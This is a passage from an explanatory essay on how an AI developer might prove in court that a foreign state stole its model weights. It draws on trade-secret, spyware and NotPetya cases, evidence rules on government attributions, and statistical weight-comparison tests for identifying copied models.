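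In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

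The timing of the evidence was a large part of the problem. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of an interest in working with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 and later. Courthouse News reported that, at a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from Ding's actions that autumn. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023 Ding had merely formed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

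In *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, Miller (2026) quotes Chhabria as calling this a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. The jurors apparently drew a conclusion about the Chinese government from evidence about Chinese companies, with little evidence linking the two, and a civil jury might do the same.

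On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, as Miller reported. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, including the company Ding had founded, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding was still appealing at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions don't establish the missing link to Beijing, because the law behind them covers foreign persons who engage in or benefit from serious trade-secret theft, whether or not a government is involved.

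Even if the espionage convictions had survived, they would not have established that a state was behind the theft. An engineer can steal weights out of patriotism without any official knowing. An intelligence service can also recruit an engineer who thinks the buyer is a private investor, in which case the state is behind the theft even though the thief never meant to help it. A developer suing a state over an insider's theft should look for contact with officials before the copying began, because a government grant or contract that came later would prove much less.

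### A satirist's two phones

The best model of a successful case is an English case about spyware. Ghanem Al-Masarir is a Saudi satirist living in London whose YouTube videos mocking the Saudi royal family had hundreds of millions of views. In June 2018 he received three text messages that appeared to come from two newspapers and the delivery company DHL. The messages contained links to Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus can copy everything on a phone and turn on its microphone and camera.

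In the two judgments titled *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Knowles (2022) let the claim go ahead and Saini (2026) awarded damages. Both relied mainly on evidence from Bill Marczak, a computer scientist at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

Marczak had been studying Pegasus for two years before hearing of Al-Masarir's phones. In 2016, under controlled conditions, Marczak clicked links that someone had sent to a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates and recorded how the spyware's servers responded. A search for other servers that responded the same way found 237 internet addresses, some of which pointed to domain names registered to NSO. Over the next two years, Marczak found a new set of 1,091 servers.

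These were proxies, machines that pass messages along to hide the computer giving the orders. Marczak sorted them into 36 groups by the command server each one communicated with, and treated each group as belonging to one government customer, or operator. Internet providers briefly store the addresses their customers look up, so a provider that had recently stored the address of a Pegasus command server probably had an infected customer. Marczak used this to find where each operator was spying. In Quebec, he found two such providers serving places where Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident, had been using the internet at the relevant times.

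Marczak called one of the operators KINGDOM. Saini gave six reasons for attributing it to Saudi Arabia:

1. NSO sells Pegasus only to governments.
2. Saudi Arabia bought it in 2017.
3. All six publicly known targets of KINGDOM had a clear connection with Saudi Arabia, and it was the only operator whose domain names showed likely infections inside the country.
4. It had no apparent targets without a Saudi connection.
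5. No other Pegasus operator appeared to have targeted anyone clearly linked to Saudi Arabia in 2017 or 2018.
6. Its web addresses suggested an Arab kingdom, such as kingdom-news.com and arabnews365.com.

Marczak then had to connect KINGDOM to these two phones. The links in the messages led to the same installation server as links sent to three other targets, and the supposed DHL message was almost identical to one that Abdulaziz received on the same day. Neither phone could update its operating system, and Pegasus is known to block such updates. At least one device on BT's network, which Al-Masarir's phones were using, had also regularly contacted KINGDOM's command servers in July, August and September 2018.

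This evidence is stronger because Marczak had linked some of the web addresses to KINGDOM before he saw the messages on Al-Masarir's phones, so nobody could accuse him of defining the group to fit the claimant.

### How hard Saudi Arabia fought

At a hearing in June 2021, Saudi Arabia argued that it was immune. To show that an exception applied, Al-Masarir had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the state was responsible for the hacking. Saudi Arabia called no expert of its own and relied on two statements from its solicitor and on written argument. It reasonably pointed out in the written argument that other customers might have used the same websites, that the Middle East has eight Arab monarchies, and that two of the six targets might have interested other governments.

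Knowles wrote that these "may be sound forensic points" to raise at a trial, but found that Marczak had answered them and that no other state was a viable suspect. Knowles also found Saudi Arabia responsible for an assault on Al-Masarir in London in August 2018. The solicitor gave evidence that two Saudi students had overheard an insulting conversation and acted on their own. But the solicitor's two statements differed on how the embassy had learned of the incident, and neither student gave evidence.

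Saudi Arabia appealed on immunity but did not challenge the findings of fact. The appeal lapsed because Saudi Arabia failed to provide security for costs, and it took no further part after December 2023. Saini decided that Saudi Arabia had no real prospect of defending the claim and granted summary judgment in January 2026 on the same hacking evidence. The award was £3,025,662.83, most of it for future earnings that Al-Masarir would lose because of severe depression. Saini expected that Al-Masarir would probably have to enforce it outside England.

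Two judges accepted the attribution, but neither heard another expert dispute it or saw anyone cross-examine Marczak. A barrister did question Marczak for two days in a 2021 family case about the ruler of Dubai's use of Pegasus, and the judge was very impressed. The method of detecting Pegasus has therefore held up under cross-examination, but the attribution of KINGDOM to Saudi Arabia has not yet been tested that way. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, concede that nobody knows how such a claim would fare against a real defence. Two of them work at the Citizen Lab, so they have no obvious reason to play down the lab's success.

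### What would carry over to stolen weights

A developer might find it easier than Al-Masarir did to link the theft to a particular operator. Marczak examined Al-Masarir's phones about six months after the messages arrived, while a well-run developer would have complete server logs from the day of the theft. Linking that operator to a state would be much harder.

Proof that Pegasus was on the phones ruled out criminals and business rivals almost at once, because only governments could buy it. Someone stealing model weights may need only a stolen password and ordinary file-transfer software. The developer could narrow the suspects in the same way only if the thief had used a tool that few others could get, such as commercial spyware that took the password from an engineer's phone. The evidence that Saudi Arabia had bought Pegasus came from its dealings with the seller, such as sales meetings,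 and an intelligence service that writes its own tools would leave no evidence of that kind.

Three of Saini's six reasons depend on KINGDOM's pattern of targets, and a theft from one developer has no pattern. Marczak attributed KINGDOM to Saudi Arabia with high confidence, but attributed another operator, MONARCHY, to it with only medium confidence. MONARCHY had two known targets, only one of them clearly connected with Saudi Arabia, and the United Arab Emirates was a plausible alternative. A theft with only one target would leave even more doubt, especially if several governments wanted the weights.

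The thieves may also have attacked chip designers, cloud companies or other AI laboratories, so the developer should compare server addresses and code with those organizations early on. If the known victims are all technology companies, the pattern would still fit several states. The most useful discovery would be that the thieves had used the same servers to target people whom only one government cares about, such as its exiled critics.

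KINGDOM's web addresses were the weakest of the six reasons, since anyone can register a name that sounds Saudi. Such addresses would be no stronger as evidence in a case about stolen weights.

### Whether a court gets as far as the evidence

Even strong evidence that a state was responsible won't win a suit against it if the state is immune. In 2019 a federal judge in New York wrote that Russia was undoubtedly the main wrongdoer in the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, but dismissed the Committee's claim against Russia. One obstacle was the entire-tort rule, which requires the whole wrong to happen in the United States. A spyware suit against Ethiopia had failed under the same rule in 2017.

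In the Ethiopian case, the infection was completed in Maryland when the victim opened an email attachment, but the programming and the intent to spy were abroad. Knowles traces the rule to a 1982 decision that relied on a congressional report about the immunity statute. According to the report, the exception was mainly meant for traffic accidents involving embassy staff.

If a bribed employee copied the weights in California, the theft might satisfy the entire-tort rule, but the developer's claim could still fail because the exception doesn't cover a state's discretionary policy decisions. In 2020 the federal appeals court that covers California held that this limit protected Qatar from a claim that its agents had hacked an American political fundraiser. States have no immunity for commercial activity, but the court held that the alleged hacking didn't qualify.

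English law is now very different. In July 2026, in a case brought by two Bahraini activists living in Britain, the Supreme Court held by three to two that a foreign agent who hacks a computer in Britain from abroad commits an act in Britain. The court's summary of the ruling, *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), explains that the British statute requires only "an act" in the country that causes the injury, so the agent and other causes can be abroad. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that people act where they are, so someone typing commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, whatever happens in London. The court assumed the facts for the appeal, and the activists must still prove that Bahrain hacked them.

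*Shehabi* would probably not help a developer whose weights were on a server in London. The exception covers only death, personal injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Anstis and colleagues note that claims for purely economic loss fall outside the exception. The developer could argue that malicious code had damaged its server, since Saini treated the installation of Pegasus as a physical interference with the phones. But the developer's main loss would come from the copying, and repairing the server might cost very little.

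The injured patient would have a better chance if the hospital were in England. An attack on its computers from abroad would be an act in Britain, and the exception to state immunity covers the patient's kind of injury. But if the state only stole the weights from servers in America and someone else used them against the hospital, the state may have done nothing in Britain and would probably keep its immunity.

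## Getting a government's accusation admitted as evidence

On 27 June 2017, hackers used the update system of a Ukrainian tax program to release NotPetya, malware that permanently scrambled the files on the computers it reached. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disabled 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops at Mondelez, the American company that makes Oreos. Mondelez claimed $100 million from its property insurer, Zurich American, which refused to pay because the policy excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

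Zurich seemed to have excellent evidence that a government was responsible. In February 2018 the White House announced that the Russian military had launched the NotPetya attack, and Britain, Australia, Canada and several other countries blamed Russia the same week. A month later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Russia, partly over the attack. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bradbury, 2023) quotes the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff as saying that insurers had thought of the case as "a little bit of a slam dunk".

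### What the Mondelez judge excluded

Illinois trial courts rarely publish rulings on evidence, and the fullest account of this one is *NotPetya*, by Silverberg and Henkind, two insurance lawyers who plainly sympathise with the insurers. Zurich offered testimony from Thomas Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. He had coordinated the departments involved, helped draft the White House statement, and made sure the relevant cabinet secretaries and experts agreed to its wording.

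The judge still excluded the statement as hearsay. Part of the basis for it was classified, so Bossert couldn't testify about that part and Mondelez couldn't fully cross-examine him on the government's reasons. The judge also excluded the Treasury's statement about the sanctions.

Zurich then had to rely on experts, including two who had worked in US intelligence. Laura Galante has directed the government's centre for cyber-threat intelligence, and Sean Kanuck is a former national intelligence officer for cyber issues. They testified that it was "very likely" or "almost certain" that the Russian military had carried out the attack. US intelligence agencies use those phrases to mean a probability of at least 80 percent and at least 95 percent, respectively, so either would meet the civil standard if the jury believed the testimony. *Zurich 'War Exclusion' Lawsuit Remains in Limbo* (Davis,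 2022) reports that Mondelez had argued before trial that "there is no publicly available forensic evidence linking NotPetya to Russia".

On 26 October 2022, the jury heard that NotPetya was a "destructive operation" and that Russia had probably carried it out (Wood, 2022, *NotPetya Came From State Actor, Not Vandalism, Jury Hears*). The parties announced a settlement the next day, when the two-week trial was due to end, so the jury never reached a verdict (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms (The Record, *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*). No appeals court reviewed the ruling on the White House statement, and the ruling does not bind other judges.

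### The public-records exception

Zurich had argued that the statement fell within the hearsay exception for public records. The federal version, Rule 803(8), covers records of an office's own activities, matters officials observed under a legal duty to report and, in civil cases, factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. An attribution would have to qualify as an investigative finding. The opponent can still keep it out by showing that its sources or other circumstances make it untrustworthy.

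The official who wrote the record doesn't have to testify, so the exception would be nearly useless if a lack of cross-examination alone could defeat it. The reasoning that Silverberg and Henkind report therefore looks incomplete.

The wording of the Illinois rule may explain the result better. The state's highest court added investigative findings to the exception less than two weeks before Mondelez sued, as part of changes summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Supreme Court Updates Rules of Evidence*. But the version in force at the trial, in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Amended Rule of Evidence 803* (2022), excludes findings "containing expressions of opinions or the drawing of conclusions". Washington's attribution of NotPetya to Russian officers was a conclusion drawn by analysts, since nobody there had watched the officers release it.

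Federal law is more permissive. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a Navy investigator had concluded that pilot error was the most probable cause of a fatal training flight crash. The Supreme Court held that the jury could hear this opinion because it rested on a factual investigation. A federal judge therefore can't exclude a government's attribution merely because it is a conclusion. The developer in the invented case could sue in federal court under the trade-secret statute. An insurer sued in state court by a policyholder from another state may be able to move the case to federal court.

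Even there, a litigant would have trouble getting a short White House statement admitted, because it announces a result without showing who investigated, when or how. The drafters of the federal rule suggested that judges consider how prompt the investigation was, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had a motive to slant the findings. NSA analysts would count as skilled, but the accused state would not have had a hearing, and the judge would have to consider what the government stood to gain from the accusation.

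Judges have admitted official findings about foreign countries as evidence. In *Bridgeway v. Citibank* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York relied on the State Department's annual human rights reports to find that Liberia's courts had not been functioning properly. But in *Pearce v. E.F. Hutton* (1987), a federal judge in Washington excluded a House subcommittee's report on a brokerage firm, largely because congressional inquiries are so political. A report that an agency must produce every year is probably easier to get admitted than a statement officials chose to issue during a diplomatic dispute.

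### Notice, sanctions and criminal cases

Zurich also asked the judge to take judicial notice of the White House statement. A court can take judicial notice of a fact, accepting it without further proof, if nobody could reasonably dispute it. Nobody could reasonably dispute that the White House accused Russia in February 2018, but whether the accusation was true was one of the parties' main disputes.

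An accusation can still be useful as evidence that officials made it. A statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true. The developer in the invented case has to show that the company selling access to the copied model knew, or had reason to know, that someone had stolen the weights. If the company kept selling access after US officials publicly described the theft, the developer could offer their statement as evidence of what the company had heard. The judge would tell the jury not to treat the statement as proof of the theft, which the developer would have to prove from its own logs.

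Sanctions are not much more useful as evidence than press statements. The Treasury can generally impose them if it has reason to believe that someone meets the legal criteria, which is an easier test than a civil claimant faces. It can also rely on hearsay and classified material.

In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. An indictment usually has far more names, dates and technical details than a press statement, but it is only an accusation. Grand jurors hear only the prosecutor's side and decide whether there is probable cause for a trial. Civil lawyers can't use an indictment as proof, but it can help them work out which hosting companies and witnesses to approach.

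A conviction is much better evidence than an accusation. Rule 803(22) lets a party use a conviction to prove any fact essential to the judgment, if the conviction followed a trial or guilty plea and the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison. Illinois has the same exception, and a pending appeal doesn't keep the conviction out under either rule.

How useful a conviction is depends on what the prosecutors had to prove. Linwei Ding's surviving convictions could help prove that Ding stole Google's trade secrets, but they are not evidence that the Chinese government was involved. The most useful charge for linking a theft to a state would be acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, which requires proof that the defendant agreed to work under that government's direction or control. If an employee pleaded guilty to copying weights as such an agent, the developer would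 have admissible evidence of both the theft and the state's part in it. Intelligence officers who stay in their own country will rarely stand trial in America, so most such convictions will involve employees or other agents living in America.

The *Han Kim* case against North Korea depended on one South Korean criminal conviction. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later explained in *Owens v. Republic of Sudan* (2017) that no other evidence linked North Korea to the pastor's disappearance.

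### Asking the government for its records

A litigant can subpoena the agency that made the accusation, but the agency will probably refuse. Federal departments have rules, called Touhy regulations after a 1951 Supreme Court case, that forbid current and former employees from testifying about their work without permission. A litigant can ask a federal judge to overturn a refusal, but the judge will usually defer to the agency. State courts generally can't enforce a subpoena against a federal agency.

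These rules affected *Owens*, in which victims of the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania sued Sudan for supporting al-Qaeda. Sudan obtained statements disputing its involvement from a former US ambassador and an FBI agent who had worked on the case against Osama bin Laden. The victims' lawyers asked to question both, and the FBI and the State Department successfully objected. Neither side had followed the regulations properly, and the courts never heard the two witnesses most likely to help Sudan answer questions.

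If disclosing the records could harm national security, the government can also assert the state secrets privilege, even in a lawsuit between private parties. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose secrets. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 bomber crash asked for the air force's accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report. When the families saw it about fifty years later, they found many details of poor maintenance but little that looked secret.

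A successful claim of privilege keeps the records from both sides. The privilege can still apply after the information has leaked to the press. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to the location of a CIA detention site in Poland, even though journalists and a European court had already described it. A judge may also dismiss a good claim if the defendant needs the secret material for a valid defence. For example, a company accused of running stolen weights might argue that the government's files show someone else took them.

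In US criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets the judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. Congress hasn't passed an equivalent law for civil cases. English civil courts can hold closed hearings, in which the judge sees the secret evidence and a security-cleared lawyer represents the side that can't see it. A British minister can apply for a closed hearing even when the government isn't a party to the case.

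The US government could declassify its evidence, but a litigant can't make it do so, and officials are most reluctant to reveal the sources that a court would most want to examine. In January 2017, they released a declassified assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's election. It had the same conclusions as the classified version but left out much of the supporting intelligence, so a jury reading it would see only part of the agencies' reasons for those conclusions.

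### Experts and inadmissible sources

Rule 703 lets an expert base an opinion on inadmissible material if other experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. The material itself doesn't become evidence. In a federal jury trial, the side calling the expert can reveal the material to jurors only if its value in helping them assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk that they will treat it as proof.

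The D.C. Circuit explained the limits in *Owens*. Three experts had concluded that al-Qaeda could not have carried out the embassy bombings as it did without Sudan's help. They relied on the earlier testimony of former al-Qaeda members, US intelligence reports and their own research. The court accepted their opinions but agreed that a party can't use an expert "simply as a conduit for introducing hearsay". It distinguished an earlier case, *Gilmore*, in which the expert had drawn conclusions that any reader of the excluded documents could have drawn.

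An expert who relies only on the White House's accusation to testify that a particular intelligence service stole the weights would be a conduit for hearsay. The opinion should be admissible if the expert reached it by comparing the thief's servers and code with those used in earlier operations, and cites the White House only as another source that agrees.

Former intelligence officers can pose a similar problem to Bossert's. They may have formed their views partly from secret material they can't discuss, and the opposing lawyer can't question them about it. An outside researcher like Marczak, who worked from internet scans and the victim's own phones in the Saudi spyware case, may know less but is much easier to cross-examine.

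### When the accused state doesn't appear

Judges accept official accusations far more readily when nobody objects to them. The D.C. Circuit has held that a default judgment against a foreign state must still rest on admissible evidence, but the trial judge doesn't have to think of every objection the absent state might have made. The appeals court will intervene over inadmissible evidence only if that evidence was clearly inadmissible and essential to the result. It has also held that expert testimony can be enough by itself.

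In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *State of Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2025), ordered China and eight Chinese bodies to pay almost $24.5 billion. The judge found that they had hoarded masks and other protective equipment early in the covid pandemic while hiding how easily the virus spread. Much of the evidence about what Chinese officials knew came from American government documents:

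- a State Department statement about illness among researchers in Wuhan
- a Homeland Security report that the government later declassified
- studies by the Congressional Research Service
- a report by the minority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee

Homeland Security had written that China "likely delayed informing the WHO" about contagion until it had bought supplies abroad. The judge went further and found that China's misrepresentations were plainly intentional. Other evidence supported this finding, including school closures and the quarantining of doctors in Wuhan, but China had no lawyer there to ask what "likely" meant or how the department knew. The minority staff report might have been excluded if someone had challenged it as in *Pearce*.

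An opponent might also have corrected a date. The Missouri judge wrote that on 2 December 2019 Wuhan officials issued a notice forbidding hospitals to release unauthorised information about the virus, almost a month before China acknowledged the virus. A federal judge in Mississippi later dated what seems to be the same notice to 30 December. If the later date is right, the notice is not evidence of a month-long cover-up.

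The Mississippi judge required even less proof from the claimant. In November 2025, in *State of Mississippi v. People's Republic of China*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi awarded about $25.1 billion over the same conduct. Citing an earlier decision in *Owens*, the judge wrote that the court had to accept Mississippi's factual allegations as true, except on the amount of damages. But the Missouri judge had quoted *Owens* as allowing courts to accept a claimant's uncontradicted evidence, and an allegation isn't evidence. This matters because section 1608(e) protects foreign states from losing on allegations alone.

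Mississippi's judgment, the second of the two, does little to confirm Missouri's. Most of Mississippi's allegations matched Missouri's word for word, and the state calculated its losses using the method of Missouri's expert. Mississippi had also submitted exhibits, and the court held a hearing, but many of the allegations the judge recited were summaries of press articles, including a *National Review* timeline of what the magazine called China's covid lies.

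Saini, the English judge in the Saudi spyware case, was more careful. He wrote that a state that refuses to take part can't complain if the court draws inferences against it, but that the court needs "a sound factual basis" and doesn't have to accept everything a claimant asserts.

A default judgment against a state may also be of limited use. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* warns that Missouri may struggle to collect. A developer also couldn't use such a judgment to prove the theft against the company selling access to the stolen model, because the judgment wouldn't bind a company that had no part in the case, and the hearsay exception for criminal convictions doesn't cover ordinary civil judgments.

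### Whether judges should admit attributions

*§ 33.12 Public Records*, part of a guide to evidence law, explains that the usual argument for admitting public records is that officials can generally be trusted to do their duty. Intelligence agencies also have skills and sources that no private litigant can match. If judges exclude their findings, the jury may decide who stole the weights on worse evidence. Before the Mondelez trial, Shniderman (2019) warned in *Prove It! Judging the Hostile-or-Warlike-Action Exclusion in Cyber-Insurance Policies* that insurers might have little more than press releases and news reports to offer as evidence.

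But political aims also affect whether a government accuses another state. Shniderman points out that governments may stay silent to avoid a diplomatic conflict, or make an accusation despite their doubts to deter further attacks and show off their technical skill. Several governments may also coordinate their accusations. Carrier Management (2019) described the statements on NotPetya as "a coordinated diplomatic action". If the governments shared intelligence, a jury could easily count the same evidence more than once.

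The case for admission is strongest when an agency has published enough detail for others to check its findings. If it lists the thief's servers and the malicious code, each side's experts can examine them, and the jury doesn't have to take the agency's word. A claimant negotiating with officials should therefore ask for technical details before asking for a more confident statement. The September 2026 advisory on distillation would be a poor substitute, since its judgment about Beijing covers only what the Chinese government probably knew.

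English law probably handles a bare accusation better than American law does. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a civil court can't exclude a statement merely because it is hearsay, but the judge must consider how much weight it deserves, taking into account factors such as whether the party relying on it could reasonably have called the person who made it as a witness. An English judge could give the White House statement modest weight because it reveals little about the evidence. American judges have more reason to keep such a statement from a jury, because jurors may find it hard to treat a White House announcement as weak evidence.

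## Comparing the suspect model's weights with the stolen ones

The developer doesn't need a government's help to prove where the model came from. The hard part is getting the weights of the model that the foreign company is selling access to. If the developer can get them, an expert can compare them with the stolen weights. A close match would be much stronger evidence of the model's origin than most litigants will ever have of who the thief was.

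### Getting access to the suspect model

The developer effectively can't get a copy that stays inside a foreign intelligence service. If the state had no immunity, a US court might order it to hand the copy over, but couldn't make it obey. The developer has a better chance of getting a copy if the weights spread. Someone might leak or publish them, or police might seize a server that holds them. If a company runs them and a court has power over that company, the developer can ask for the weights in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence.

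To get that far, the developer must set out a plausible case against the company without having seen the weights. Plaintiffs in trade-secret cases often have this problem. They usually argue that the defendant had access to the secret and then produced something suspiciously similar, or produced it suspiciously fast.

*WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 decision about self-driving cars, is an encouraging example. According to the opinion, published by the Caselaw Access Project, WeRide's hardware director copied 1,192 files to a USB device shortly before leaving, wiped a company laptop and joined a Chinese competitor called ZZX. WeRide found none of its claimed trade secrets on the device. But ten weeks after the director left, ZZX showed a video of a driverless car stopping for pedestrians and passing slower vehicles. WeRide's expert thought it impossible to develop that software independently in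 ten weeks, even with a full research staff. ZZX and its American affiliate, AllRide, replied that they might have started earlier, but gave no evidence of when they had started. The two companies also mounted the radar at the front centre of the roof, an unusual position that suited WeRide's code.

The judge found that WeRide would probably win against both companies and allowed WeRide's outside lawyers and experts to examine the companies' source code. ZZX objected, citing Chinese secrecy law. The judge left that objection to a magistrate judge, but wrote that the importance of the code weighed heavily in favour of disclosure.

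WeRide never had to prove the copying at trial. The court imposed terminating sanctions, which decide a case against the sanctioned party, because AllRide had purged emails, wiped laptops and servers, and corrupted key source code. The parties then settled, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020). A company that deletes a stolen model after the developer sues would risk the same penalty.

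Elon Musk's company xAI had much less success against OpenAI. Eight xAI employees left for OpenAI around the same time in 2025, and xAI alleged that two of them had taken source code and other confidential material. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) describes allegations that the two had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted app and downloaded files while negotiating their job offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). One of the two engineers had never started at OpenAI, because xAI had obtained an order preventing it.

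Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. When xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, Lin refused and wrote that the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on a presentation that one engineer gave while OpenAI was recruiting, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June Lin dismissed the new complaint too, without permission to amend again, because asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

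The developer in the invented case would have a stronger claim than xAI's, because it would accuse the company of running the stolen model, not merely of hiring people who had had access to it. It would still need facts to support the accusation, and before discovery most of them would have to come from the suspect model's answers.

Some of the usual circumstantial evidence of copying is weaker for AI models. The law firm Beck Reed Riden cites *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, in which a judge let a claim proceed because the defendant's software had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's. But a model can acquire another model's odd mistakes through distillation, without its weights being copied. Rapid development, the argument from *WeRide*, is also less persuasive because a company can download a powerful open model and start selling access to it within days.

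A company that the court orders to produce its weights might produce the wrong ones. The developer's expert should run the model the company hands over and check that it gives the same answers as the one the company sells to customers. The developer will also have to let someone see its own weights, but it could ask for an order like WeRide's, which would give access only to outside lawyers and experts.

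### Shuffling the units

If the company had changed nothing, the expert would only need to compare hashes. But further training slightly alters many of the weights, so the hashes would no longer match. The expert then has to decide whether the two sets of billions of numbers are more alike than those of unrelated models would be.

The solution relies on the way developers train a model, which is to fill it with random numbers and then adjust them. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements that are interchangeable at first, so chance determines which unit ends up doing which job. A copy keeps every unit in its original place, but if two developers train models separately, the first unit in one is no more likely to resemble the first unit in the other than to resemble the five-hundredth.

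Suppose a tiny layer has three units and a single number describes each one. The numbers are 2, 5 and 9 in the developer's model and 3, 5 and 8 in the suspect. The expert adds up the differences, and then does the same for every other order of the developer's units:

| Order of the developer's units | Differences from 3, 5, 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 (the real order) | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 |
| 5, 2, 9 | 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 |
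| 2, 9, 5 | 1 + 4 + 3 | 8 |
| 5, 9, 2 | 2 + 4 + 6 | 12 |
| 9, 2, 5 | 6 + 3 + 3 | 12 |
| 9, 5, 2 | 6 + 0 + 6 | 12 |

The real order gives the closest match. If the models were unrelated, each of the six orders would be equally likely to match best, so the real order would do so one time in six. That makes the p-value 1/6, or about 0.17, which is weak evidence. With four units there would be 24 orders, and the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.04.

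This is a permutation test. A real layer has far too many possible orders to try them all, so the expert tries a random sample:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. A p-value of 0.01 means that unrelated models would match at least this well about 1 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 1 percent chance that the models are unrelated. To estimate the probability of copying, a court also needs to consider the rest of the evidence.

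### Tests on 21 models

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into white-box tests, which inspect the models' weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they are meant to disprove, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. This is true if each model started from its own random weights, even if both developers used the same training data.

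The p-value is provably valid under two conditions. The random starting weights must favour no unit over another, and the training method must treat all units alike, so that shuffling the units before training would only shuffle them the same way in the finished model. Standard methods generally meet both conditions, but a method that trains some units faster than others according to their position would break the second.

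Only the developer's own model has to meet the conditions. The proof holds however the company trained the suspect model, so the developer doesn't have to trust the company's account of the training. The company can try to disguise a copy, but it can't make a false match more likely for an unrelated model without using the developer's weights.

A test with 99 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. For each layer, a program pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions. Statisticians know how often unrelated models would agree by chance, so the program can calculate the p-value without shuffling. It then combines the layers' p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Two layers that each give 0.1 combine to about 0.056, and ten such layers combine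 to about 0.0008.

They tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. In 69 of the pairs, one model was derived from the other or both came from a common ancestor. The tests identified all 69. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value, 99 shuffles | p-value, paired units |
|---|---|---|---|
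| Llama 1 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is the most impressive case because its makers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 2. The tests also matched Llama 2 70B with Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in 2024.

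A p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ is smaller than ordinary computer arithmetic can reliably represent. A jury shouldn't take it as the chance that the expert is wrong, because a mistake such as loading the wrong file is far more likely than that.

### Disguised copies

A thief who knows about these tests can shuffle the stolen model's hidden units and reorder all the connections to match. The model then gives exactly the same answers, but its units are no longer in the same places as the original's, so the tests will probably miss the copy.

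Zhu and colleagues designed another test that works even if the thief has reordered the model's hidden units. In many language models, two sets of weights feed each hidden unit, and a thief has to reorder both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The test therefore matches the units in one model to those in the other twice, once using each set of weights. If one model is a copy, the two matchings should agree.

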